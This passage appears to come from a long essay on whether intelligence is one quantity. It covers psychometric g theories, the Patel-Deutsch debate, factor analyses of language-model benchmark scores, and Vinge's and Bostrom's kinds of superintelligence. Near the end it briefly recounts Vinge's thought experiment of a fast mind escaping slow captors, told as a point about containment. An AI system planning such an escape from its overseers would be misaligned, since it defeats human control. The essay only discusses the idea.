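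Other critics, including the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, argued that the model fits the evidence badly. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on the general factor. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks should share many elements. Brain damage can destroy one ability and spare others, which is hard to explain if every test draws on elements from all over the mind. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, doubt that these findings are robust.

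Correlations between test scores can't alone determine whether a factor model or Thomson's model is correct. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) notes that Thomson's model can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of correlations that a factor model produces. *Measuring mental capacity* likewise finds the two models statistically indistinguishable, though they give very different accounts of how the brain works.

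### Mutualism and process overlap

In Thomson's model, tests correlate because each measures a mixture. A later theory, mutualism, explains how abilities that start out unrelated could become correlated as a child grows up. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposed the theory, borrowing equations that biologists use for species that help one another. For instance, better short-term memory helps a child develop better ways of solving problems, and those methods let the child use memory more efficiently.

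In the model, each mental process grows towards a limit of its own, and progress in every other process pushes it further. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼ × xⱼ

where xᵢ is the final level of process i, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help it gets from process j. The sum covers all the other processes.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each, and drew the limit for each process independently. Without any help between processes, the final levels were uncorrelated. When they set the strength of that help, M, at 0.05 for every pair of processes, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. The correlations were also about 0.5 when they removed the help and used limits that correlated at 0.5, as a common cause might make them.

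Weak influences have such a large effect because each process is influenced by fifteen others and influences them in turn. The average limit in the simulation was 3, but the average final level was 12. Raising one process's limit by 1 raises its own final level by 1.14 and that of each other process by 0.19. Each of a person's abilities therefore depends partly on the sum of all their limits. One simulated person may do well because of limits that favour memory and another because of limits that favour language, yet both will have a high g.

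A long-term study by Nancy Bayley found in 1949 that tests in the first three years of life predict adult scores poorly. The theory would also explain this, because at that age the processes have not yet had time to influence one another. The psychologist Gilles Gignac has objected that g is already stable from the age of three, when the correlations should be weaker than they are later if the theory is right. Van der Maas and Kan dispute the premise of his argument.

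Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory focuses more on what happens during a test. Most tests require both a specific ability, such as handling words or picturing shapes, and executive processes, which keep attention on the goal and hold information in mind despite distractions. Someone who loses track of the instructions on a third of the questions will lose marks on mental rotation and also on vocabulary, however many words they know.

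These processes act as a bottleneck, whereas in Thomson's model each skill simply adds to the score. Kovacs and Conway (2019) report in *What Is IQ?* that correlations between tests are weaker among people with higher overall ability, which a bottleneck explains but simple addition does not. On their account, these people seldom fail through lack of control, so their scores depend mostly on their specific abilities. People's worst performances also predict g better than their best ones do, as one would expect if g largely reflects failures.

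Kovacs and Conway say this does not bring back a single cause, because the executive processes are a group of largely separate controls and no one of them needs to be involved in every test. That claim is open to challenge. Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) reanalysed data to show that attention control is closely related to g. If attention control proved to be one mechanism, the bottleneck would be much closer to Spearman's idea.

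### Evidence for a single cause

The rival theories show that g can arise without a common cause, but they don't rule one out. Supporters of a common cause point to how consistent the factor is. If g depended heavily on the choice of tests, different batteries would give different factors. In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues compared batteries that different people had constructed. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the factors correlated at above 0.95.

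That result rules out g being an accident of one set of tests, but it doesn't favour a common cause over Thomson's skills. Suppose two psychologists each build a battery in which every test uses a random half of the same 1,000 skills. Any two tests will correlate at about 0.5, whether they come from the same battery or different ones. Spearman's correction divides 0.5 by the square root of 0.5 × 0.5, which gives a correlation of 1 between the two batteries' general factors, even though no common cause produced either factor.

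A more direct approach is to look for the cause of g in the brain. Jensen suggested that g reflects the speed of mental operations, and Eysenck suggested that it reflects how efficiently nerve cells transmit signals. Tredoux gives a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and intelligence in adults, which corresponds to about 16 per cent of the variance. Kovacs and Conway call the condition of the white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, a promising candidate, but say it accounts for only 10 per cent of the variance in g. Partial influences like these are at least as consistent with g having several causes as with it having one.

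Some patients with brain damage lose spatial ability but keep verbal ability, and others the reverse. This is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the theory, in which people use one general ability for both, because damage to that ability should impair both. A defender can reply that the damage affected only the specific abilities below g. That reply is consistent, but it leaves the general ability without a known location or a separate function.

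Scores on g also predict education, job performance and health. These predictions don't show whether g is a single cause or only an index, because either can predict well. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) give the example of a set of poor thermometers, whose readings correlate because one real quantity, temperature, affects them all. Kovacs and Conway instead compare g with socioeconomic status, an index that summarises income, education and social standing but doesn't cause them. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* says that researchers regularly confuse the statistical factor with a single underlying cause.

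After more than a century, researchers still have no agreed candidate for the cause of the general factor, so it is safer to interpret the factor as an index. This still supports a limited form of the claim that intelligence is a single quantity, since one number summarises a good part of the differences between people.

### General factors in animals

Researchers have also looked for g in other species, where vocabulary and schooling can't explain it. Krakauer cites 2003 work by Louis Matzel and colleagues as evidence of a general factor in mice. He also cites a 2017 review by Judith Burkart and colleagues as extending the argument about correlation and cause to general intelligence across many species.

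A general factor in mice would show that the pattern doesn't require language or culture. But the same rival explanations apply as in humans. Mice that learn quickly in several tasks might share a better learning mechanism, or they might just be healthier, hungrier or less frightened of the apparatus. A frightened mouse is likely to do badly in a maze even if it is good at learning mazes.

Finding a general factor in both mice and people would not put the two species on one scale, because each factor would describe only how members of one species differ from each other on tasks they can do. Comparing the species would still require a shared list of tasks and a choice of how to weight them. Researchers could then look for a factor in the average scores of many species, but it might have different causes from the factor within any one of them.

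### Patel and Deutsch on literacy and twins

If people differ in general ability for physical reasons, that seems to conflict with Deutsch's view that all humans are universal explainers. Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on this in an episode of his podcast, *David Deutsch - AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*. They used "hardware" to mean the brain as a machine and "software" to mean the knowledge and ways of thinking that run on it. Deutsch allowed that some software may be genetic and present from birth, but said this doesn't make it unchangeable.

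Patel began with the National Adult Literacy Survey, in which he said 21 to 24 per cent of Americans were at the lowest level, unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch accepted that severe brain damage can make a task impossible, but said that if the figure was 24 per cent, the cause was "definitely not hardware". He compared these adults with his colleague Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. When migration forced them to, members of Deutsch's family had learned languages they never expected to speak.

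Patel found it mysterious that the same people also take worse-paid but less demanding jobs and do worse on academic tests. The "more parsimonious explanation", he said, was that they had less cognitive power. Deutsch replied that a culture arranges its jobs and signs around what its educated members already know. If work required fluent Mandarin, Hall would end up in low-level jobs, and it would be wrong to attribute that to his brain.

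Deutsch's reply on literacy succeeds as a defence, because a reading test records what people can do now. Someone who reads fluently only in Vietnamese would fail a test in English. Patel's appeal to simplicity doesn't settle the matter, because one bad start at school could also lead to poor reading, low test scores and worse jobs. But Deutsch offers no evidence for his "definitely". Physical traits such as height vary across the whole population, so a hardware disadvantage could affect more than a few people with brain damage.

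Patel then said that the IQs of identical twins adopted by different families correlate at 0.8, about as closely as one person's scores on different days. He named no study for the figure, and the comparison implies too much. If retests also correlated at 0.8, Spearman's correction would raise the twin correlation to 1, leaving no differences in IQ for upbringing to explain. If retests correlated at 0.9, the corrected figure would be 0.89. But if the twins' homes were no more alike than any two homes, even an uncorrected 0.8 would mean that most of the differences in IQ among such people are associated with something twins share before adoption.

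Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere, and compared this one to accidental matches, such as one between an actor's films and outbreaks of bird flu. That part of his reply fails because accidental matches turn up when someone searches through thousands of unrelated quantities, whereas researchers choose in advance to study twins, for an obvious reason.

He also suggested that the twins might share some unnoticed trait, perhaps in their appearance, that leads adoptive parents to treat them alike. This treatment, perhaps between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, would determine their IQ. Parents could do this without knowing it, since they respond to far more about their children than they could list.

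This is possible, but the effect would have to be extremely strong. If the trait correlates with treatment at *a*, treatment correlates with IQ at *b*, and nothing else links the twins' scores, those scores will correlate at *a*² × *b*². When *a* and *b* are both 0.7, which would be very high for anything about child-rearing, the twins' scores correlate at only 0.24. For the scores to correlate at 0.8, *a* and *b* both have to be about 0.95. Spreading the effect over a thousand traits doesn't change this, because their combined effect has to be just as strong.

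If Patel's figure is roughly right, his argument about twins is stronger than Deutsch's. An inherited difference in the brain is a more plausible explanation than parents across different cultures responding almost perfectly to a trait that nobody has identified. Deutsch could have made the stronger reply that genes might affect a child's curiosity or patience, which would lead the child to read more and acquire different knowledge. That knowledge could then improve other abilities, as mutualism proposes, so much of the result would be learned even though the initial difference was inherited.

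The twin correlation also can't show that anyone's ability is fixed, because it would stay the same if every child in a country gained 15 points. Kovacs and Conway cite gains of up to 15 IQ points per generation on tests of abstract reasoning, a trend called the Flynn effect. Genes don't change fast enough to explain these gains, so they support Deutsch's broader point that culture can make a large difference to test scores.

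An inherited difference in speed or memory, which Deutsch allows for, could produce the twin correlation even if the faster and slower learners could both reach the same explanations, given enough time and help. So although Patel is right about twins, this does not show that some people could never understand quantum computing.

### What an IQ score measures

An IQ score gives a person's position within a population. Test publishers usually try out a test on a large sample and convert the results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, is 15. A score of 130 is two standard deviations above the average, higher than the scores of about 98 per cent of people. It doesn't mean 30 per cent more intelligence than a score of 100, because the scale has no point that represents zero intelligence and its points are not units that can be added up.

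If everyone became able to think twice as well, publishers would have to recalculate the conversion from raw scores to IQ, and the average IQ would still be 100. Factor analysis also discards information about absolute performance, because it rescales every test to the same average and spread, as in the three-test example. A highly intelligent species and a much less intelligent one would therefore produce the same correlations if their members differed from one another in the same pattern.

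Kovacs and Conway point out that g describes differences between people, so the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities but no g. A million identical copies of one brilliant machine would also have no g, because they would not differ from one another.

The scale therefore ends near the top of the human range. On the usual bell curve, an IQ of 190 corresponds to about one person in a billion, or about eight people alive today. An IQ of 200 corresponds to about one in 76 billion, which is far more people than are alive. Saying that a machine has an IQ of 1,000 gives it a rank in a population that doesn't exist. The machine could take the same test as people, but once it had answered every question correctly, its score would not show whether it was slightly or vastly better than the best human.

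Extending the general factor found in humans upwards would be risky even with harder questions, because the correlations between abilities are weakest among the most able people. A single number therefore summarises their abilities least well, and any comparison with a greater mind would have to start at their end of the range. The narrow range of human scores is also no evidence of a ceiling, just as a ranking of the world's sprinters does not show how fast a cheetah can run.

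## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

Researchers can look for a general factor in AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. They then analyse how scores on different benchmarks correlate across models, as psychologists do with human test scores. Most of this work concerns large language models, which are programs trained to predict the next word of a text and used for tasks such as answering questions and writing code.

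These studies have consistently found a positive manifold, meaning that scores on different tests are positively correlated. For example, a model that scores higher than other models on science questions usually scores higher on arithmetic too. The researchers disagree about how many further factors there are and why the scores are correlated.

### From three factors to one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and two colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. One of the colleagues was Andrew Conway, a co-author of process overlap theory. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Judging whether a film review was favourable depended mostly on comprehension, and predicting the next word of sample texts depended mostly on language modelling. They had only two more models than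 tasks, and far fewer models than psychologists would want, so they checked their results with a second statistical method.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, the psychologist who had objected to mutualism, followed with a much larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), which covered 591 models and 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. They nevertheless preferred to call what they had found "achievement". Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and practised skill, from fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac thought the models' scores fitted the description of crystallised intelligence well and found little evidence of fluid intelligence.

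The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Kaiser's rule keeps every component that accounts for more variance than a single test does (an eigenvalue above 1). Horn's parallel analysis is usually stricter. It generates random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keeps only components larger than chance would normally produce. A 2026 study by Maimon and colleagues relied partly on Kaiser's rule and found eight factors in 60 models' scores on 44 benchmarks. Later studies that used parallel analysis on large leaderboards have mostly found one.

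### The effect of model size

Language models differ enormously in size, measured by their number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Larger models tend to do better on most tasks, so a general factor might mainly reflect size.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tested this on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. The leaderboard closed in March 2025. The test used 19 sets of puzzles from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Scores on two sets that involve looking up facts in a list correlated at 0.93, while scores on a set about sport and one called "Web of lies" correlated at only 0.11. In a standard factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the puzzles shared. Model size accounted for 47 per cent of the differences between models on that factor.

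When Kearns subtracted the score predicted from a model's size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the positive manifold, but much of it remains unexplained.

Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. When he accounted for size and corrected for the way percentage scores flatten out near the top and bottom of a test, the dominant factor split into two, with 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variance. But the split was almost the same, at 41 and 37 per cent, when he kept the correction and left out size. So the correction broke up the factor, and adding size did little. Both new factors still tracked size.

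If making a model larger improves it at nearly everything, size is a real common cause of the correlations, so dismissing it as a stand-in is also odd. Psychologists have never found a common cause of this kind for people. Size need not work through one mechanism, however, because extra parameters could improve many separate skills, just as a bigger budget could improve every department of a university.

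Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, examined more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard on six benchmarks and compared six structures for the scores, ranging from separate abilities to a single factor. They preferred one in which every question depends on a general factor and on a second factor specific to its benchmark. The general factor rose steadily with model size, but several of the specific ones hardly changed.

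Instruction following was one of the exceptions to the pattern of general improvement. Once Hardy and colleagues had controlled for the general factor, a model's ability to follow precise instructions depended mostly on how its developers had tuned it after the main training. Some of the same tuning was associated with worse results on MuSR, a test of more informal reasoning, though that association was less reliable.

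They also recalculated the ranking using the general factor alone. The new ranking broadly agreed with the published one, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but only one of the models in the published top 1 per cent stayed in the top 1 per cent. A single number can therefore separate strong models from weak ones without reliably showing which of the top models is best.

### Krakauer's study of change over time

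Krakauer asked whether the general factor has changed as the technology has. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42 per cent of the possible scores were available, because early models were never tested on the newer benchmarks and developers had stopped reporting many of the older ones.

Eight benchmarks had enough overlapping scores to compare. All 28 correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.82. He then took the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks:

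- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects
- GSM8K, primary-school arithmetic problems
- MATH, problems from mathematics competitions
- HumanEval, short programming exercises
- GPQA Diamond, science questions at doctoral level

The first principal component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance and gave the five benchmarks almost equal weight. On a scale from 0 for the weakest model in the group to 100 for the strongest, GPT-4 scored 58 and its successor GPT-4o scored 86. OpenAI's o1-preview and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 both scored 100.

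Ninety per cent is far more than the 40 to 60 per cent usual in human test batteries, but the comparison exaggerates how unified AI abilities are. Psychologists normally compare people of about the same age. Krakauer's set of models includes GPT-4, released in March 2023, and reasoning models from late 2024 onward, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. If psychologists tested five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds together, vocabulary would correlate strongly with running speed, because the older children would be better at both.

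Krakauer adjusted for this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model lay above or below it. Release date accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance, depending on the benchmark. After the adjustment, all the correlations were still positive and the first component still accounted for 77 per cent of the variance. Models that scored well for their release date on one benchmark tended to do so on the others.

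He also divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately. For this he left out GPQA Diamond, which gave him 22 models and four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

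Krakauer calls this the rise and fall of the general factor. He argues that in the second period every developer followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, so abilities improved together. Developers then began to specialise, and reasoning models separated skill at long chains of reasoning from breadth of recall.

The last period contains only four models, and Krakauer says that the second factor he sees there cannot be confirmed statistically. Four models are too few to establish even a first factor. If four models were tested on four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would explain about 60 per cent of the variance on average, because so few scores can easily correlate by chance. With a very large number of models, it would explain 25 per cent.

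Another possible, simpler explanation for a fall in correlations is that scores are nearing the maximum. By late 2024 the best models were close to full marks on several of these tests. When all the models score between 90 and 95 per cent, a few badly worded questions can decide their order, and correlations drop even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

The earlier drop, between the second and third periods, is based on seven or eight models in each period. It also appears on the five-benchmark battery, where the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 to 77 per cent, so it is plausible that scores became somewhat less correlated in 2024. But when Krakauer pooled all the models on the four-benchmark battery, the first component still accounted for 93 per cent.

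He then removed the general factor and examined what was left. Models that did better than expected at competition mathematics also tended to do better than expected at doctoral-level science. Primary-school arithmetic and programming were linked in the same way, and correlations between the two pairs were negative. Krakauer concludes that beneath the general factor, models gain some abilities at the expense of others.

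The negative correlations are weak evidence for such a trade-off. Removing an evenly weighted total leaves each model with remainders that add up to about zero, so a model that is above expectation on one benchmark must be below it on another. With five benchmarks, this alone forces the average correlation between remainders to about −0.25, and Krakauer reports −0.24. Which benchmarks pair together may still be informative. But when he adjusted for date and left the general factor in, even arithmetic and doctoral-level science correlated at 0.47, so models that were ahead at one were usually ahead at the other.

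Krakauer strongly emphasizes a change in the direction of the general factor, meaning the weights it gives to different benchmarks. The largest change was 6.4 degrees, when he added the model DeepSeek V3. Two sets of weights this close would rank most models almost identically.

### Newer models and economic tasks

Two studies from 2026 use scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests many models on the same benchmarks under the same conditions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

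Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a copy of the leaderboard from 6 July 2026. His main analysis covers 12 benchmarks and 96 entries with scores on all of them. Some models appear more than once, at different effort settings. Four of the benchmarks are meant to resemble paid work, such as professional assignments, command-line tasks and customer service for a bank. Zhu wanted to know whether these economic benchmarks measure anything that ordinary tests do not.

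Zhu set out four hypotheses before the analysis. The first principal component explained 79.4 per cent of the variance. Its eigenvalue was 9.53, above the limit of 1.79 for random data, while the second component's eigenvalue was 0.91, below its limit of 1.57.

| Hypothesis | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One factor dominates | Over 50% of shared variance | Met, at 74.5% |
| 2a. The factor tracks release date | Date explains at least 30% of it | Met, at 50.5% |
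| 2b. Adjusting for date weakens it | A fall of at least 15 points | Missed, at 14.9 points |
| 3. Economic benchmarks form their own factor | A separate factor after adjusting for date | Not met |
| 4. Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | A clear gain overall and on most of the four benchmarks | Met with linear methods, reversed with others |

The miss on 2b is less informative than it looks, because the 14.9-point fall has an uncertainty range from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. When Zhu counted each model only once, the fall was 24.1 points. The third hypothesis failed because parallel analysis kept only one factor after the adjustment, so there was no second factor for the economic benchmarks to belong to.

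For the fourth, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in economic scores, and three factors accounted for 81 per cent. The gain disappeared with methods based on decision trees, but those fitted the economic scores less well. Three factors also predicted most of the ordinary benchmarks slightly better. A single number therefore captures most of the differences between these models but leaves out a little useful information.

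### Putting old and new models on one scale

Few models have been tested on the same full set of benchmarks, because benchmarks go out of use as models improve. Zhu reports that Ho and colleagues dealt with this in 2025 by combining 38 benchmarks into one capability scale for 179 models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

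Such scales borrow from item response theory, a method psychologists use to score people who have answered different questions. In a simple version,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50 per cent.

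Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks, an easy one of difficulty 0 and a hard one of difficulty 3. An old model took only the easy benchmark and scored 50 per cent, so its capability is 0. A newer model scored 88 per cent on the easy benchmark and 27 per cent on the hard one, so its capability is 2. The latest model took only the hard benchmark and scored 88 per cent, so its capability is 5. The old and latest models never took the same benchmark, but they can be compared because the newer model took both benchmarks.

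A scale like this can extend past the point where IQ stops being meaningful if each new benchmark overlaps with the previous ones. Like IQ, it has no true zero, because adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged.

The formula also gives each model a single capability value. This assumes that one dimension is enough, so the resulting smooth line cannot be evidence that it is. A model with uneven scores could get the same value as one that does moderately well at everything. The factor analyses are a better test of how much such a scale leaves out, and they suggest that it leaves out fairly little on the usual benchmarks for models that differ widely in date or size.

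### Uneven abilities

Benchmark scores can have a strong general factor even when every model is much better at some tasks than others. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on text puzzles and 10, 15 and 20 on the same puzzles shown as pictures. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, and one factor explains all the variance, but every model is still far worse with pictures. Factor analysis cannot detect this gap because it discards the absolute level of the scores.

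Haznitrama and colleagues found such a gap when they gave three tests adapted from clinical psychology to ten models that were recent at the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. In the second test, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening any that can no longer contain one. In the third, the test-taker sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning.

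On text versions of the tests, the best models matched or exceeded the people. Performance fell on image versions, and several models scored close to zero on the hardest image version of the box search. In one comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from images alone and 0.99 when it also received the same information as text.

People showed a different pattern. They solved 81 per cent of Raven's puzzles when shown as pictures, according to an earlier study, but only about 44 per cent in the symbolic text version. In the box search, they lost points mainly because they forgot which boxes they had opened, and they scored 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had that record but often failed to use it.

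Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored low on roughly the same versions as people did. For the other eight models, the order of difficulty was unrelated to the human order or partly reversed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this sort of profile strange intelligence. The evidence is limited, since only 9 to 11 people took the tests that Haznitrama and colleagues ran themselves, and newer models may have narrowed the gap with images.

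The results also show that a general score can miss some abilities. A model's average over the three clinical tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on standard benchmarks, but its score on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated with that benchmark average at only 0.09. With ten models, neither figure is precise, but a correlation so near zero is a reason to doubt that standard benchmarks cover visual reasoning.

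### Why the scores rise together

Progress over time is the largest known influence on the correlations. Zhu points out that adjusting for release date also removes real improvement, since later models have better data and training methods. The adjusted figures therefore measure only how models differ from others of their own time, and are not a corrected estimate of the size of the general factor.

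Developers also train models on large, overlapping collections of internet text that include law, arithmetic and computer code. A developer who collects more text, or filters it better, is likely to improve the model in all these subjects. This resembles Thomson's account of human scores, in which tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of skills.

Hardy and colleagues note that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified or merged versions of a few original models, so four thousand entries are much less informative than four thousand independent test-takers would be. The four studies also relied on only two leaderboards, one used by Kearns and by Hardy and colleagues, and the other by Zhu and by Haznitrama and colleagues. Their agreement therefore doesn't count as four separate confirmations.

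Developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and try to do well on them. A company with enough money can work on mathematics, coding and science questions at once, with separate teams and separate training data. Its model would lead on all three even if progress in one didn't help with the others. Benchmark questions can also leak into the training data, so that a model's score partly reflects memorized answers. Kearns lists this leakage among several reasons not to equate a benchmark score with an ability.

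All of these would make the general factor look stronger. Saturation, when the best models approach full marks on a benchmark, makes it look weaker, and may have done so in Krakauer's last period. A 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated.

The choice of tests matters too. Most benchmarks are text-based and resemble school exams or office work. Zhu reasonably left the one benchmark that uses images out of his main analysis because too few models had taken it, but that analysis therefore lacks the kind of task on which Haznitrama and colleagues found models weakest. No study here includes folding laundry or finding the way through an unfamiliar building. Adding such tasks might or might not lower the general factor's share considerably, but nobody has tested enough models on them to know.

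### How far a general score can predict

A general factor is useful in practice because it helps predict how models will do on new tasks. In Zhu's test, an average of other benchmarks predicted economic scores well, so someone choosing between two models for a new kind of office task could reasonably start with the one that has the higher overall score. The prediction works best when the new task resembles the old ones and the models' overall scores are far apart. But Zhu's test was fairly easy, because when he hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still available to predict it.

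Predictions for a different kind of task are much less reliable. HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, correlated at just 0.04 in Krakauer's data, although both use text and belong to the standard set. Few models had scores on both, so the correlation may change with more data. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model far ahead on one benchmark will be equally far ahead on another.

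Successful prediction also doesn't identify a mechanism. Krakauer looked for one by removing the general factor and checking whether the same benchmarks stayed linked from one period to the next. The link between competition mathematics and doctoral-level science fell from 0.92 to 0.13 within about a year, while some other links hardly changed. He calls the result mixed, and seven models in each period are too few to support a much firmer conclusion.

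Two AI models could have the same benchmark scores for different reasons. Researchers can investigate those reasons by changing one part of a model and testing it again, an advantage psychologists lack. If training only on chess improved a model's translation, legal reasoning and programming by similar amounts, that would be evidence of a shared mechanism. If each subject improved only when developers added data about it, a high general score would mostly reflect how many subjects they had worked on.

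## Ways a mind could exceed ours: faster, larger, or different in kind

A benchmark score can show that a machine does better than people, but not why. The machine might think faster, combine the work of many minds, or use ideas that people could never form. Deutsch rules out only the last of these.

### Vinge's fast dog

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished faster thinking from a deeper kind of superiority in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind equivalent to a human one but much faster. To show that even this mind would be hard to contain, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. For each day the captors experienced, the prisoner would have about 2,700 years to plan an escape.

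Vinge's "strong superhumanity" would involve more than running a mind faster. He found it hard to describe precisely, so he used the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed. He doubted that even a thousand years of dog life would give it any human insight, though the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the mind before speeding it up.

The example makes it plausible that some minds have limits that speed does not remove, but it leaves open whether human minds have such limits. Deutsch can agree about the dog because he thinks people have crossed a threshold that dogs have not.

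Vinge expects that strongly superhuman minds could exchange information far faster than speech or writing allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit a problem. Such a life would be very strange, but people can understand a description of two minds merging their memories without being able to do it themselves. These features therefore don't require thoughts that we can't understand.

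### What a thousandfold speed-up would give

Bostrom's speed superintelligence would be several orders of magnitude faster than a human mind. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation (a detailed simulation of a brain) running on fast hardware.

If such a mind ran a thousand times faster than a person, it would do a century of thinking in about 37 days. It could finish a four-year degree in a day and a half if the teaching were equally fast. The outside world would seem almost frozen to it, and a cup dropped from one metre would appear to take seven and a half minutes to reach the floor.

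Work that depends on the outside world would speed up much less. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, five of them spent thinking and five spent waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond. Thinking a thousand times faster would cut the first five years to less than two days but leave all the waiting, so the drug would still take about five years. Proving theorems would speed up far more, because it involves little waiting.

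A human-like mind might also make poor use of the extra time. Bostrom notes that it might go mad or fall into a rut, and that with a fixed memory it would eventually have to forget something for each new thing it learned. Vinge thought that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would reach that age in a few calendar years.

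More time does not help a mind that cannot form a concept the problem requires. Suppose a program searches for the rule that gives how far a dropped ball falls in a given time, but it can test only rules in which the distance is a fixed multiple of the time. The correct rule uses the square of the time. Running the program a thousand times faster only makes it reject the wrong rules sooner, but if it could square numbers, it could find the correct rule even at its original speed. A program that can square numbers differs in kind from one that cannot, meaning that more speed, memory or copies would not remove the difference.

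Until someone finds the missing idea, it is hard to tell whether it is out of reach or only very difficult. Suppose a person has one chance in 10,000 each year of thinking of it. The person would need 10,000 years on average, and a mind a thousand times faster would need ten. If the chance is zero, the faster mind would never find it either. But a century of failure would be weak evidence that the chance is zero, because at one chance in 10,000 a year, a century of work would still fail 99 per cent of the time.

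### Many minds working together

Bostrom counts a group of minds as a collective superintelligence only if it vastly outperforms any current system across many very general domains. Companies and academic fields already solve problems that no individual could, but none comes close to this standard. The standard depends on which systems exist at the time. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, and Bostrom says humanity today might count as nearly superintelligent by the standards of that time.

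To illustrate the idea, Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one in every ten billion people is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. Bostrom expects new ideas to appear there very quickly, but he adds that such a civilisation might not be wise and might destroy itself.

A reader's comment below *Superintelligence 5* challenges the assumption that more scientists produce proportionally more discoveries. Using four lists of significant advances, the commenter found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The commenter guessed that the number of scientists had risen by about as much, which would leave the total number of advances roughly unchanged, and blamed the way science is organised. Scientists have time to read only a small share of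 what their colleagues publish.

Another reader, who had experimented on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, thought the easy discoveries had run out. The first experiments involved little more than placing graphene on a surface and attaching wires. A few years later, a publishable experiment could involve stacking sheets of graphene and another material, wiring the stack and then destroying the surface underneath, while keeping everything perfectly clean.

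The same reader also suggested that people single out only the top discoveries of any period. If historians always list about the same number of great advances per decade, the number per scientist will fall as science grows, whatever the scientists achieve. The figures are therefore poor evidence that extra scientists contribute nothing. But MegaEarth's geniuses might still spend much of their time racing one another to the same results.

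*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable collective could, at least as well. Suppose a job consists of 1,000 steps, each of which takes a person one day. If the steps are independent, either 1,000 people or one mind a thousand times faster can finish in a day. If each step depends on the one before, the people need 1,000 days, while the fast mind still needs only one. A group may benefit from its members' different approaches, but a fast mind could try different approaches in turn if it could think of them.

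### Bostrom's case for quality superintelligence

Bostrom uses the term quality superintelligence for a machine that thinks no more slowly than people do and is also "vastly qualitatively smarter". He admits the idea is murky because nobody has experience of minds above the human range, so he argues from minds that lack abilities most people have.

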